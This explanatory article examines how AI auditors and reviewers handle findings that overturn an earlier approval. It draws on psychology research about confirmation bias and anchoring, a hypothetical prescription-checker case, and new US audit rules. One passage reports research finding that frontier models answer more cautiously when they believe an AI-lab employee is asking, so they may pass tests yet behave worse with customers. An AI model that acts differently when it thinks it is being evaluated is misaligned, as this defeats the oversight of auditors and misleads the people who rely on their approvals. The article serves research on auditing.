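# How auditors and reviewers respond to findings that reverse an earlier approval of an AI system

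## What does it mean for a finding to reverse an approval of an AI system?

Someone usually approves an AI system before it goes into use. An *approval*, or sign-off, is a recorded judgment that the system may be released or used, or that it meets a stated standard. For example, a developer's safety team clears a model for release, a certifier issues a certificate, or a hospital's purchasing committee signs a contract. A *reversing finding* is later evidence that, if reviewers accept it, obliges them to withdraw, narrow or suspend the approval.

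How reviewers respond to such a finding depends a good deal on who they are. The *original reviewer* is the person, team or organisation that gave or supported the approval. A *re-review* is a new examination of an approval already given, and a *fresh reviewer* is a re-reviewer who had no part in the approval. Original reviewers usually know the system better, but they also have a past judgment to defend. Psychologists have studied how this affects people in many settings, but direct experiments on AI auditors are rare.

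### Who approves AI systems

The developer is nearly always the first to review a model. Its safety staff test the model, compare the results with the company's own policy and recommend release or delay. Some set out their reasoning as a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the largest companies to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they review their risk assessments and safeguards when they decide to deploy a model.

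Sources disagree about which outside reviewers count as "external" auditors. In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) reviewed 341 academic audit studies and the work of regulators, law firms, journalists, civil society groups and consultancies. They define an audit as an independent assessment of an identified target against stated expectations, with accountability as the aim. They call auditors "internal" if they have a contract with the audited company and "external" if they don't. AI companies and the White House use the words differently. The "external auditors" in the news in December 2026 are firms under contract, which Birhane and colleagues would call internal.

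Outsiders with no contract to review an AI system seldom approve one, but an academic group or a newspaper can still produce the finding that reverses an approval. They often have poor access to the system, and they risk corporate retaliation and attacks on their methods once they publish. Birhane and colleagues found that only some AI audits brought about the results the auditors wanted, and that recalls, redesigns and bans were fairly uncommon. Some of those audits may have been weak, so this doesn't prove that companies judged the evidence unfairly, but it does mean that even a sound finding may lead to no action.

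Certification bodies sell a more standardised product. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) describes a joint offering from the American accountants' institute AICPA and the company AIUC. It combines an established type of report on a firm's controls with a certificate for AI agents, and includes quarterly retesting.

Governments differ in how much assessment of AI systems they require. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a law firm's comparison, notes that the EU requires conformity assessments for certain high-risk systems. Vietnam requires assessment and independent testing of high-risk systems before deployment and again after significant changes. In the US, an executive order of June 2026 lets the federal government vet the most advanced systems for national security risks for up to a month before release, Newsday reported. Developers take part voluntarily,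 and officials have no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

The final approval comes from the organisation that buys the system. It rarely has the means to test a frontier model from scratch, so its approval often rests on somebody else's. If that earlier approval is reversed, the buyer's should be reviewed too, though the buyer may be the last to hear of the reversal. At any of these stages, an *LLM judge*, a large language model used to assess the work or behaviour of an AI system, may do part of the reviewing.

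### What an approver vouches for

In a hypothetical example, a company sells a prescription checker, an AI system that reads a patient's list of medicines and warns the pharmacist about dangerous combinations. In March an outside reviewer, Halloran, tests version 1 on 300 dangerous pairs of drugs, and it catches all of them. Halloran signs a statement that version 1 misses no more than 1 dangerous pair in 200 when pharmacists use it for adults in high-street pharmacies.

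That statement covers one version, one use and one standard, based on the evidence available in March. It does not cover version 2, use by children, or whether the checker gives good advice about doses. Approvals also differ in how much confidence they are meant to give. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for third-party assessment of leading AI companies, sets out a scale of "AI Assurance Levels" to indicate this.

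Readers of an approval easily overlook its limits. Desai, who has a commercial interest in the point because his or her firm sells AI assurance, warns that customers may mistake a narrow favourable report for an endorsement of the whole system. Critics can also overlook those limits and announce that a finding has overturned an approval that never covered the matter.

The Illinois audits show how much the scope of an approval matters. The auditor has to report whether the developer substantially complied with the Act's requirements on frameworks and disclosure, not whether a given model is safe. Suppose a developer follows its published framework, releases a model and then learns that the model can help an amateur make a pathogen. That finding counts against the developer's decision to release the model, but it does not reverse the auditor's report unless it also shows that the developer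 skipped a step the auditor had recorded as done.

### Four kinds of reversal

By October Halloran's approval could be in trouble for any of four reasons.

| Kind of reversal | What somebody finds out about the checker | Was the March judgment wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Missed fault | It overlooks drugs that pharmacists enter under a brand name, and version 1 already did so in March | Yes |
| Changed system | A June update made it overlook several blood thinners that version 1 recognised | No |
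| Changed use | A children's hospital has adopted it, and it overlooks combinations that are dangerous only to newborns | No |
| Changed standard | The regulator now permits 1 miss in 1,000, and the checker misses 1 in 400 | No |

In all four cases the approval can't stay as it is. Halloran might suspend it until the developer has fixed the brand names, narrow it to adults, or withdraw it. But only a missed fault makes the original statement false. After the June update it is still true that version 1 met the standard. The newborns were never part of the statement, and a miss rate of 1 in 400 was well within the limit that applied in March. A reviewer can concede any of those three findings without embarrassment, so there is reason to expect the most resistance to the missed fault.

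"Wrong" here means that the judgment was false, not necessarily that Halloran was careless. A checker that misses 1 dangerous pair in 100, twice the permitted rate, will get through a test of 300 pairs without a miss about one time in twenty (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). Anyone who tests a sample can be unlucky in this way. Leaving every brand name out of the test is harder to excuse, because pharmacists type brand names all day.

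In principle, a simple test can distinguish a fault the reviewer missed from a problem caused by a later change. An auditor can run the approved version in the use the approval named and measure it against the standard in force at the time. If it fails, the fault was there when the reviewer approved it. This works only if the developer has kept that version and the approval was specific. If the approval just calls the system "safe", without specifying a version, use or standard, the original reviewer can always blame an update or careless users.

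Frontier models add a complication because they may behave differently when tested. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes work that the nonprofit lab Transluce published in August 2026. Its researchers kept the tasks the same and varied who the model was led to believe it was talking to. The effects were small on average, but answers tended to be more cautious when the supposed user worked at an AI lab. If a model passes its tests partly because of this caution and then misbehaves with customers, the new use can appear to be the cause. It is better to count this as a missed fault, at least where the approval was meant to cover customers, because the tendency was present when the reviewer approved the model.

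Standards can also change in the developer's favour. The Illinois Act lets large developers define their own risk thresholds and requires them to review their frameworks at least once a year, with a published justification for any material modification. While a stricter threshold may reverse an old approval, a looser one can preserve a doubtful approval, so reviewers have reason to ask whether the developer changed the threshold before or after the unfavourable finding.

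### How a reviewer can misjudge a finding

Suppose the finding is the missed fault. In October a pharmacist sends Halloran a log in which the checker let through warfarin, a blood thinner, together with Diflucan, a brand of the antifungal fluconazole. Taking the two together can cause serious bleeding.

Halloran could doubt the log without being biased, because pharmacists mistype things and some reports are mistaken. The strength of a piece of evidence depends on its *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the system is unsafe than if it is safe. Suppose six in ten unsafe checkers would produce a log like this within a month, compared with one in ten safe ones. The ratio is then 6, which is enough to call for a closer look but not to settle whether the checker is safe. The judgment becomes biased when something other than the evidence determines how much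 weight the log gets. Four concepts from psychology and research on organisations describe this kind of bias, and none is specific to AI.

In *motivated reasoning*, a person's wish to reach a particular conclusion affects how they seek or judge evidence. Halloran dreads telling the client that the March approval was a mistake. So Halloran refuses to consider the pharmacist's log without a full technical record of the session, even though Halloran accepted the developer's own logs in March without one.

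*Confirmation bias* is the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes, whether or not one wants it to be true. Halloran has nothing at stake and no preference about whether the checker is faulty. But Halloran remembers that it caught the interaction between warfarin and fluconazole in March, assumes that the pharmacist made a typing error, and looks only for signs of one.

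*Selective exposure* means choosing information that agrees with one's view and passing over information that does not. Every month, Halloran receives the developer's summary of successful warnings and a folder of complaints from pharmacists, but reads the summary and never gets round to the complaints.

*Escalation of commitment* is persisting with a failing decision because one made it oneself. Halloran reads the log, accepts that the fault is real and watches two attempted repairs fail. Halloran then recommends a third, with the checker still in use, reasoning that abandoning the approval now would waste the work that went into it. A reviewer new to the case would suspend the approval. The term is easy to confuse with *escalating a finding*, which means passing it to someone with more authority to act on it, and which may be what Halloran should do.

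The four often occur together, and it can be hard for an outsider to tell which one is affecting a reviewer. Halloran might ignore the complaints folder out of dread or out of confidence in the checker. The remedy depends on the cause. Removing a reviewer's stake in the outcome should weaken a wish but may do little to change a belief, and a new reviewer who starts by reading Halloran's favourable report could form the same belief.

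### Why the question is pressing in December 2026

A number of new reviewers are about to start work on systems that other people have already approved. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's term for AI. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported, it describes four layers of control:

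- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment
- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board, which receives the reports and sees that the company fixes what they identify

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding.

The dates came later, on 3 December. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December, according to a White House statement quoted in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The companies will also "aim" to have their board committees meet by 31 January 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for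 finishing.

The companies' current models are already on the market with the approval of their own staff, so the first serious criticism these auditors make of one may well reverse that approval, and it will go to people who backed the release. Desai objects that the accord leaves open who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest. There is also no agreed standard for a rigorous AI audit, as Krywko reported in September. A company that dislikes a finding will therefore have plenty of room to dispute the method.

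Illinois became the first state to mandate independent audits of frontier AI developers when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, as the bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* confirms. Cooley gives 2028, which is when the framework and audit duties begin. Every frontier model developer with annual revenue above $500 million must retain a third party each year to audit its compliance, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the company first qualifies, whichever is later.

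The bill text has several safeguards against an auditor who defers to the developer. Neither side may hold a financial interest in the other, payment may not depend on the result, and the lead auditor must sign the report. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days. But the audit subsection does not limit how many consecutive years a developer may retain the same firm. A firm that finds substantial compliance in 2028 could return in 2029, find a deviation it missed the first time, and have to decide whether to put that in writing.

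## Do reviewers treat evidence differently after they have signed off?

The firm that returns in 2029 could misjudge the deviation it missed, either when its staff choose which records to open or when they decide how much weight to give what they read. Decades of experiments suggest that people who have made a decision tend to favour supporting evidence at both stages. But the size of the tendency varies widely, and a randomised trial with researchers acting as peer reviewers found no sign that they were reluctant to change their first scores. Most of this evidence comes from psychology laboratories. The studies closest to AI review tested online workers and members of the public, none of whom had approved anything.

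### What people choose to look at

Most studies of selective exposure use a version of the same experiment. Participants make a decision or state an opinion, then choose what to read from a list of articles, half with titles that plainly support their view and half with titles that plainly oppose it. *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* (Hart, Albarracín and colleagues, 2009) pooled 91 such studies with just under 8,000 participants. On average, people preferred information that supported their view by d = 0.36 (95% confidence interval 0.34 to 0.39), where d is the difference between their interest in the two kinds of information, in standard deviations. Psychologists would call that a small to moderate effect. It corresponds to odds of 1.92 to 1, so if reviewers could open only one of two folders, about 66 in 100 would open the one that supported them.

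The preference differed widely between conditions, including some that bear directly on auditors, such as commitment. In the studies that varied commitment, the preference was 0.43 for highly committed people and 0.15 for those with little commitment. Hart and colleagues classed people as highly committed if, for example, they had justified their view to an audience, expected to have to do so, or had freely put a lot of time or effort into it. An auditor who has spent weeks on a report, signed it and presented it to a board would presumably qualify.

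Usefulness mattered even more. When the disagreeable information was more useful for the task, such as preparing to debate the other side, the preference reversed to −0.39. That figure comes from only 11 groups of participants, but it suggests that a reviewer's instructions could make a big difference. A reviewer told to prepare the strongest case against an approval has a practical reason to start with the complaints.

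Leaving people free to change their minds did not clearly help. In the main analysis, the preference was about the same for reversible and irreversible decisions (0.37 and 0.36), but a more conservative analysis found a stronger preference when people could still reverse the decision. So calling an approval "provisional" may not make the reviewer who gave it more curious about its faults.

The preference for agreeable articles also depended on the quality of the information. It disappeared when the articles came from people with no expertise and was 0.41 when the agreeable ones came from experts. But the two sides were nearly always equally expert, so these figures can't show whether people were avoiding strong criticism because it was more threatening or just seeking strong support.

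Together, the motivational factors that Hart and colleagues examined explained only about a fifth of the variation between results. The topic also accounts for some of the variation. The preference was 0.46 for politics but only 0.20 for business and organisational questions, which are the closest to a decision about releasing a product. These averages cannot predict how a particular auditor will search.

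*Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation* reports three studies in which people's earlier preferences had no effect on which information they selected. Participants said they looked for a balance of good and bad points. However, they interpreted information that suited their preference more favourably, both before and after they made their choice. If this pattern is general, a reviewer who leans towards approval will read the evidence with a bias even before signing off, and even if the search for evidence was fair.

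### One item at a time, or all together

In most of these experiments, participants could see the whole list of articles before choosing, but auditors rarely see all the evidence at once after an approval. A complaint might arrive in June, a failed test in August and a news story in September, and each time someone has to decide whether to look further.

In *Confirmation Bias in Sequential Information Search After Preliminary Decisions*, Jonas, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2001) asked students in Munich to decide provisionally whether health insurance should pay for alternative medicine as well as conventional treatment. The students could then read up to 16 one-page expert statements before giving a final answer. A two-sentence summary of each statement made clear which side it took, and the researchers had checked beforehand that the arguments on the two sides were about equally strong.

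In the first experiment, with 36 students, half saw all 16 summaries together and asked for an average of 3.17 supporting statements and 2.39 opposing ones. The other half saw the summaries two at a time, one from each side, and read any statements they requested before the next pair appeared. They asked for an average of 5.28 supporting statements and 2.94 opposing ones. The gap between supporting and opposing statements was three times as large in this second group, at 2.33 compared with 0.78.

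Almost all the extra reading was of supporting statements. Students who saw the evidence in instalments read no fewer opposing statements than the others, and Jonas and colleagues suggest that this pattern may often be a sensible compromise between avoiding mistakes and avoiding indecision. For an auditor, the danger depends on the time available. Halloran, the reviewer of the prescription checker, might open as many complaints as before, then spend the rest of the week on reassuring summaries and leave the remaining complaints unread.

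A second experiment, with 60 students, separately tested two factors that the first had combined, which were seeing the summaries one by one and reading each statement before choosing the next. The gap was clearly larger when students saw the summaries one by one (2.77) than when they saw them together (1.03), while the timing of the reading had no significant effect. Jonas, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2001) found the same difference between the two ways of presenting information in a further study, reported in *Konfirmatorische Informationssuche bei simultaner vs. sequentieller Informationsvorgabe*.

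One possible explanation is that people try to be balanced but lose track when evidence arrives bit by bit. If so, showing them their own record should help. In the third experiment, 17 students chose from eight summaries one at a time. The experimenter then gave them a sheet with their choices marked and another eight summaries to choose from all at once. The students didn't correct themselves in the second round, where the gap was 1.12, compared with 0.94 in the first.

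Jonas and colleagues favour another explanation. They argue that people who see one item at a time keep asking what it means for their decision, and become more attached to the decision as a result, while people who see a full list tend to compare the items with one another. To test this, a fourth experiment had some students rate how credible and persuasive each statement was likely to be, and how competent its author seemed, before deciding whether to read it. Among students who saw the summaries one at a time, the rating task cut the gap from 3.07 to 1.07, about the same as among those who saw them all together. Students who saw the summaries one at a time without the rating task also reported more commitment to their decision than those who saw the full list (8.40 against 6.33 on a ten-point scale), but no more confidence that it was right.

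An audit firm could copy both conditions with little effort. It could collect findings and review them in batches, or have staff rate the source of each finding before they consider what it means for the approval. But students who did the rating task still judged supporting statements more credible than opposing ones (6.54 versus 4.26 out of ten) and more than twice as persuasive. The task led them to ask for less supporting material, but not for more opposing material. Batching also has a drawback, because urgent safety reports shouldn't be held until the next review.

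These experiments were small, with 15 to 18 people in each condition, and covered one topic about which German students had strong views. Only 16 of the 173 participants chose to exclude alternative medicine, and in two of the experiments that minority preferred to read information against their own choice. The results are mostly about supporters of alternative medicine, many of whom probably already held that opinion. The experiments give good evidence that the way people receive information affects which information they seek, but weaker evidence that making a decision, as opposed to holding an opinion, causes the bias.

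It is also unclear whether the preference for supporting information lasts throughout a search. Jonas and colleagues saw no consistent change, but Fischer, Lea and colleagues (2011), in *The process of selective exposure*, concluded that the preference weakens as the search goes on. If Fischer and colleagues are right, a long re-review would be safer than a quick one.

### How people weigh what they find

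The standard account of biased weighing comes from the psychologist Ziva Kunda, who distinguished two kinds of goal in "The case for motivated reasoning" (1990). People with an *accuracy goal* want to reach the right conclusion, whatever it is, so they take more care and use the methods that seem most reliable. People with a *directional goal* want to reach a particular conclusion. They still reason, but they draw selectively on the memories, rules of thumb and standards of proof that lead to it.

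Kunda also argued that this bias has a limit, because people need to be able to build a case that would look reasonable to an outsider. When the evidence makes that impossible, they give up the conclusion they wanted. The bias should therefore be greatest where the evidence is ambiguous or the rules for judging it are loose. Halloran's demand for a full technical record from the pharmacist is reasonable in itself, and only the comparison with March reveals the bias. Because there is no agreed standard for AI audits, a reviewer with a directional goal can usually find a reasonable objection.

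In an experiment by Ditto and Lopez (1992), people tested their own saliva with a paper strip, supposedly for an enzyme deficiency. Some believed that the strip's behaviour meant they were healthy, others that it meant they had the deficiency. Those with the bad news took longer to accept that the test was finished and were more likely to test themselves again. On this view, people accept good news after a quick look and examine bad news more closely rather than simply rejecting it.

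Checking a result twice sounds harmless, but it does harm if reviewers do it only to bad results. Take a hypothetical safety test that gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, for safe and unsafe systems alike. A reviewer who runs it once will pass 10% of unsafe systems. Now suppose the reviewer accepts every pass, repeats every fail, and goes by the second result. An unsafe system gets through if it passes the first time (0.10) or fails and then passes (0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09). The reviewer now passes 19% of unsafe systems, nearly twice as many, although every single test was honest and each repeat had a plausible reason. (This assumes that errors in the two runs are independent.)

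Scientific training does not seem to stop people from favoring evidence that agrees with their beliefs. Koehler (1993) had scientists judge research reports on extrasensory perception, and they rated a report's quality higher when its results matched what they already believed. Some of that may be reasonable, because a result that contradicts a great deal of earlier evidence is more likely to be a mistake. Scientists resemble auditors more than most experimental subjects do, because judging other people's methods is part of their job.

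Jonas and colleagues, summarising work by Ditto and others, note that people do accept conflicting arguments and take them into account when the arguments are strong and valid. So reviewers are probably much more likely to accept a finding that reverses their approval if anyone can reproduce it in five minutes than if it rests on a disputed statistical method.

### Bias without a motive

All the explanations so far involve a wish to defend something, but confirmation bias can occur without one. Rollwage, Loosen and colleagues (2020), in *Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias*, used a task that hardly anyone could have feelings about. Participants watched moving dots, judged whether the dots were going left or right, and stated how confident they were. They then saw a second sample, which always moved in the same direction as the first, and answered again, so anyone who had made a mistake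 had a fair chance to correct it.

The researchers ran three studies, with 28, 23 and 25 people. They altered the display, which made people slightly more confident but no more accurate. In the first study, people whose confidence rose more also tended to have a larger drop in how often they changed their minds (a correlation of −0.69), which left them less likely to correct a mistake.

To find out why, Rollwage and colleagues fitted a model in which evidence pushes a running total towards "left" or "right", and the person answers when the total reaches one of two thresholds. Confidence could prevent a change of mind in two ways. It could start the total for the second decision closer to the original answer, which may be reasonable, since a confident person has often seen better evidence the first time. Or it could change how far new evidence moves the total, so that evidence counts for less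 because it contradicts the original answer. The data showed both effects, and the second was stronger. Brain recordings in the third study were consistent with this, since activity after a confident choice followed confirming evidence closely and hardly responded to contrary evidence.

A related brain study, *Confirmation bias through selective readout of information encoded in human parietal cortex*, found that sensory areas of the brain recorded contrary evidence as precisely as other evidence. The bias lay in how people used the evidence for their next judgment. Judging moving dots is very different from reviewing a safety case, but the results suggest that a reviewer could take in a contrary finding accurately and still not let it affect the verdict.

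Confidence seems to affect the search for information differently. Hart and colleagues found that the preference for agreeable information was weaker among people with high confidence (0.23) than among those with low confidence (0.45), perhaps because confident people expect to be able to answer criticism. Together with the dots experiments, this suggests that less confident reviewers may avoid reading complaints, while confident reviewers may read them readily without changing their minds. However, the two bodies of research measured confidence very differently, and nobody has tested both effects in the same people.

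### A trial that found no anchoring

The best evidence on the other side comes from academic peer review, where reviewers score a paper, read the authors' reply and may then change the score. Authors often complain that reviewers won't change their minds. At the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2016, reviewers changed the score in only 9.8% of 12,154 reviews. That doesn't prove bias, since many replies may not have justified a change.

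In *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review*, Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023) used a randomised trial to test whether reviewers anchor, meaning that they start from an initial value and adjust too little. They recruited 108 researchers in computer science and related fields, all with a doctorate or working towards one, and asked each to review one paper, which the team had invented, for a mock conference. The paper's main result, shown in an animated graph, was that the proposed method raised a score from 2.21 to 2.63 on a five-point scale.

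The control group saw the animation. The experimental group saw a frozen frame in which the score had risen only to 2.23, so the method looked nearly useless. After this group finished their reviews, the experimenters told them that a technical error had frozen the graph, showed them the animation and let them revise their review scores. Both groups had now seen the same evidence. If reviewers anchored on their first scores, the revised scores would stay below the control group's.

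Liu and colleagues compared the groups using a statistic called A, the probability that a randomly chosen reviewer from the control group gave a higher score than one from the experimental group. Ties count as half, so 0.50 means no difference.

| Score | A before revision | A after revision |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation (quality of the paper's evidence) | 0.64 (p = 0.0096) | 0.49 (p = 0.61) |
| Overall | 0.59 (p = 0.058) | 0.50 (p = 0.61) |

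The frozen graph had lowered the scores, and the difference disappeared after the correction. These reviewers appear to have updated as they should.

The trial's test of the Overall score could have missed even total anchoring, in which nobody changed a score. The second comparison would then have repeated the first and given p = 0.058, just above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The Evaluation score provided a better test, because total anchoring would have given p = 0.0096.

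If the two groups behind the Evaluation result were equal in size, A has a standard error of roughly 0.056, and the observed 0.49 is compatible with a true value of up to about 0.58 (0.49 + 1.645 × 0.056). Total anchoring would have put A at 0.64, so reviewers probably did not keep much more than half of the original gap. A trial of this size would detect total anchoring about four times in five, but anchoring half as strong only about one time in three. The result is therefore good evidence against total anchoring but poor evidence against slight anchoring, where reviewers revise most of the way.

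The design also made it easy for reviewers to change their minds. Liu and colleagues deliberately blamed a technical fault, to exclude any urge to punish authors for a mistake. The reviewers hadn't made a mistake either, because their low scores were correct for the graph they had seen. In the terms used for Halloran's prescription checker, the trial resembles a changed system much more than a missed fault. The revision also went from criticism to praise, in an unpublished review of an invented paper, whereas an auditor who withdraws an approval goes from praise to criticism of a client's product, on the record.

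The trial still shows that writing down a judgment doesn't by itself make experts ignore clear new evidence. If auditors do resist findings that reverse their approvals, the cause probably has more to do with blame, ambiguity or what they stand to lose.

### The closest evidence from AI

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied people who had to check the answers of a more knowledgeable AI system. They were interested in *scalable oversight*, the search for ways people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In both studies, the AI's preferred answer was right 75% of the time.

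In the first study, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They answered once on their own and again after talking to the model GPT-3.5. Their accuracy rose, but only to 71%, and they would have done better by accepting the model's answer every time. Half of them had first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, and this half was less inclined to follow the model. After the conversation, the odds they gave to its preferred answer had roughly tripled, compared with a roughly fivefold increase for the others. They were more accurate than the others on the questions the model got wrong, but not significantly more accurate overall.

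The second study is closer to an audit. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the UK to work through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers estimated the probability of each of two answers, read an answer with reasons from the more capable model, GPT-4, and estimated the probabilities again. They knew the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Then they spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without AI, and gave a final probability.

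When the model was wrong, doing research made people more confident in the wrong answer on average. They moved towards the model's answer less than when it was right, so the research did some good. Confidence in wrong answers rose even in the second wave of the study, in which participants earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Giving half of the freelancers a list of AI-written questions to investigate didn't help. They got 73% of answers right, against 74% for the rest. Experts thought that only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to be useful to a non-expert.

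Recchia and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias. They suggest that people's confidence may have grown whenever they found support for *any* of the model's claims. A wrong answer from GPT-4 might contain six true statements and one false one, and somebody who checks the six will feel more reassured by each. An auditor could plausibly make the same mistake with a long safety case, where a false statement may sit among far more true ones.

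Other explanations are possible. The freelancers were mostly not experts, the questions were hard, and an honest search can turn up misleading sources. People may also trust machines in particular, a tendency known as automation bias. Recchia and colleagues did not vary people's initial beliefs while holding everything else constant, so they can't separate these causes. A comparison group of ten people did the research without seeing any AI answer and got 73% right, the same as the others. Two of the ten scored higher than all 106 freelancers in the main study. The comparison group was too small to show that seeing the answer did harm, but its results give no sign that seeing the answer helped.

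None of the freelancers had approved the model themselves, so they resemble a new reviewer who reads someone else's favourable conclusion before starting work. If the result carries over, such a reviewer may finish an independent investigation more confident in a mistaken approval.

The other AI study tested whether people can read performance figures fairly. Hemesath and Tepe (2025), in *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy*, showed German adults small tables of invented results and asked which of two systems had done better. In one table, conventional cars completed 223 test drives without a safety-critical incident and 75 with one, while self-driving cars completed 107 without and 21 with. The self-driving cars did better, with incidents on 16% of their drives compared with 25% for the conventional cars, but the conventional cars may look better at a glance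 because 223 is the biggest number.

Some people saw a table in which conventional cars did worse, and others saw the same figures with the labels swapped, so that conventional cars did better. A control group saw the figures labelled only "automobile A" and "automobile B". Hemesath and Tepe had already measured everyone's general attitude to AI. Other tables covered parking permits and predictions of whether prisoners would reoffend. The parking study had 1,692 respondents, and the study of cars and prisoners had 2,464.

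Attitudes to AI made no difference to whether people got the parking table right when its labels were neutral, but had a large effect when the label included "artificial intelligence". People whose attitude strongly matched the right answer were then about 20 percentage points more likely to find it than the control group, and people whose attitude strongly conflicted with it were more than 20 points less likely. The effect was similarly strong for self-driving cars. For the prisoners, an unwelcome answer reduced accuracy but a welcome one didn't increase it. Views on whether the government should regulate AI mattered much less than general feelings about the technology.

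The arithmetic in the neutral tables was identical, so only the label can explain the difference. But the 20-point figures apply to people at the extremes of the attitude scale, and many respondents found the task hard. Just 52% got the parking table right, barely better than chance. A professional auditor would work out the percentages, which leaves little room for attitudes to interfere. Bias among auditors is more likely to affect questions that arithmetic can't settle, such as whether a test was realistic or a failure was important.

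### How far these people resemble auditors

| Study | Participants | What they had already judged | What they would lose by changing their minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jonas and colleagues | 173 students | A policy question, provisionally | Nothing |
| Rollwage and colleagues | 76 volunteers | The direction of some dots | Nothing |
| Liu and colleagues | 108 researchers | One invented paper | Almost nothing |
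| Recchia and colleagues, second study | 106 freelancers | Their own first estimate of each answer | Nothing; some could earn a bonus by being right |
| Hemesath and Tepe | 4,156 German adults | AI in general | Nothing |

The last column shows the biggest difference from professional auditing. An auditor who withdraws an approval may lose a client and some reputation, and may face questions about who was harmed while the approval stood. None of these experiments included such consequences, so they probably understate the motive to resist. They may overstate other sources of error, because auditors have more time, better access to the system, colleagues who read their drafts and, usually, a written method they have to follow.

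Professional status alone doesn't seem to protect people much against favoring agreeable information. Jonas and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by their own group in which managers from banks and industrial companies made an investment decision and preferred supporting information at least as strongly as students had in similar experiments. Christensen and Moynihan (2020), who used the design from which Hemesath and Tepe borrowed their tables, reported that politicians were harder to debias than the general public. In the meta-analysis by Hart and colleagues, groups that did not consist entirely of students showed a stronger preference for agreeable information (0.66) than university students did (0.35), though only 13 of the 300 groups were of this kind.

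Peer reviewers gave the most encouraging result, and their skills are the closest to an auditor's because they assess technical claims against loosely defined standards. The freelancers' task was the closest to an auditor's, since they were checking the output of an AI system that was usually right, and their result was one of the most worrying. Neither group had ever told a client that a system was safe. Researchers would have to recruit professional auditors to isolate the effect of signing off, randomly assign them either to approve a system themselves or to take over a colleague's file, and then give both groups the same finding that reverses the approval.

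## When is it reasonable to stand by an earlier approval?

Even an auditor with no stake in an approval should sometimes keep it after reading a finding against it. Any good evidence for the approval still counts, and one complaint rarely outweighs months of testing. So resistance alone does not show motivated reasoning. To judge whether a reviewer resisted too much, an outsider needs some idea of how much the finding should have changed a fair reviewer's mind. The outsider can estimate this with probability theory if the reviewer is willing to put rough numbers on the evidence. Experiments can help show when people's wishes distort their judgment, but the relevant ones mostly concern political opinions in the United States, and none tested auditors or AI reviewers.

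### How far a finding should move a reviewer

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a probability when new evidence arrives. It is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the finding = odds before the finding × likelihood ratio

The odds here are the chance that the system is unsafe divided by the chance that it is safe.

Halloran approved the prescription checker in March after it passed a test. Suppose that half of all such checkers are unsafe, and that 5% of unsafe checkers and 95% of safe ones pass the test. After the test, the chance that the checker is unsafe is 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. In October a hospital reports that the checker has a serious fault. Suppose such a report is four times as likely for an unsafe checker as for a safe one. The odds that the checker is unsafe rise to 4 to 19, which is a chance of 4/23, or about 17%.

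Halloran should now be much more worried than before, but should still think the checker is probably safe. If Halloran had started with even odds, the same report would have raised the chance that the checker is unsafe to 80%. Critics who know only about the report may expect that large a change and mistake anything less for stubbornness. The legal scholar Dan Kahan warns researchers against the same mistake in *"Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm" (PMRP)*. He points out that people can weigh contrary evidence properly and still keep their position, with less confidence, because their earlier evidence was strong.

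### Why "probably safe" may not be enough

Whether the approval should stay also depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose keeping the approval of an unsafe checker is ten times as bad as withdrawing the approval of a safe one, and count the smaller harm as 1. If the chance that the checker is unsafe is 17%, keeping the approval has an expected harm of 0.17 × 10 = 1.7 and withdrawing it has an expected harm of 0.83 × 1 = 0.83, so Halloran should withdraw it. The two are equal when the chance is 1 in 11, or about 9%, and withdrawal is the better choice above that.

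It is therefore right to withdraw approval, even though the system is probably safe. A reviewer who calls the checker "probably fine" is correct, but that is not a reason to keep the approval. By the same arithmetic, the approval was right in March, when the chance was 5%.

Two reviewers can agree about the evidence but disagree about how bad each mistake would be. If a mistaken approval is only four times as bad as a mistaken withdrawal, the threshold is 20% and the approval can reasonably stay. Pharmacists who would have no other checker might argue for a ratio like that. A reviewer could also choose it just to keep the approval, so it helps to write down the ratio before any finding arrives. Reviewers can often suspend an approval instead of withdrawing it. If Halloran can suspend this one for a week while somebody repeats the test, a mistaken suspension does less harm than a mistaken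 withdrawal, so the threshold for suspending is below 9%.

### What happens when a reviewer discounts the evidence

Suppose Halloran takes the hospital's report seriously but gives it less weight than it deserves. A simple way to model this is to raise the likelihood ratio to a power between 0 and 1, where 1 gives the report full weight and 0 gives it none. With a power of 0.3, the ratio of 4 shrinks to about 1.5. The chance that the checker is unsafe then rises only to 7%, so Halloran keeps the approval in place. Halloran's estimate has moved in the right direction, and Halloran could honestly claim to have considered the report, but the decision is wrong.

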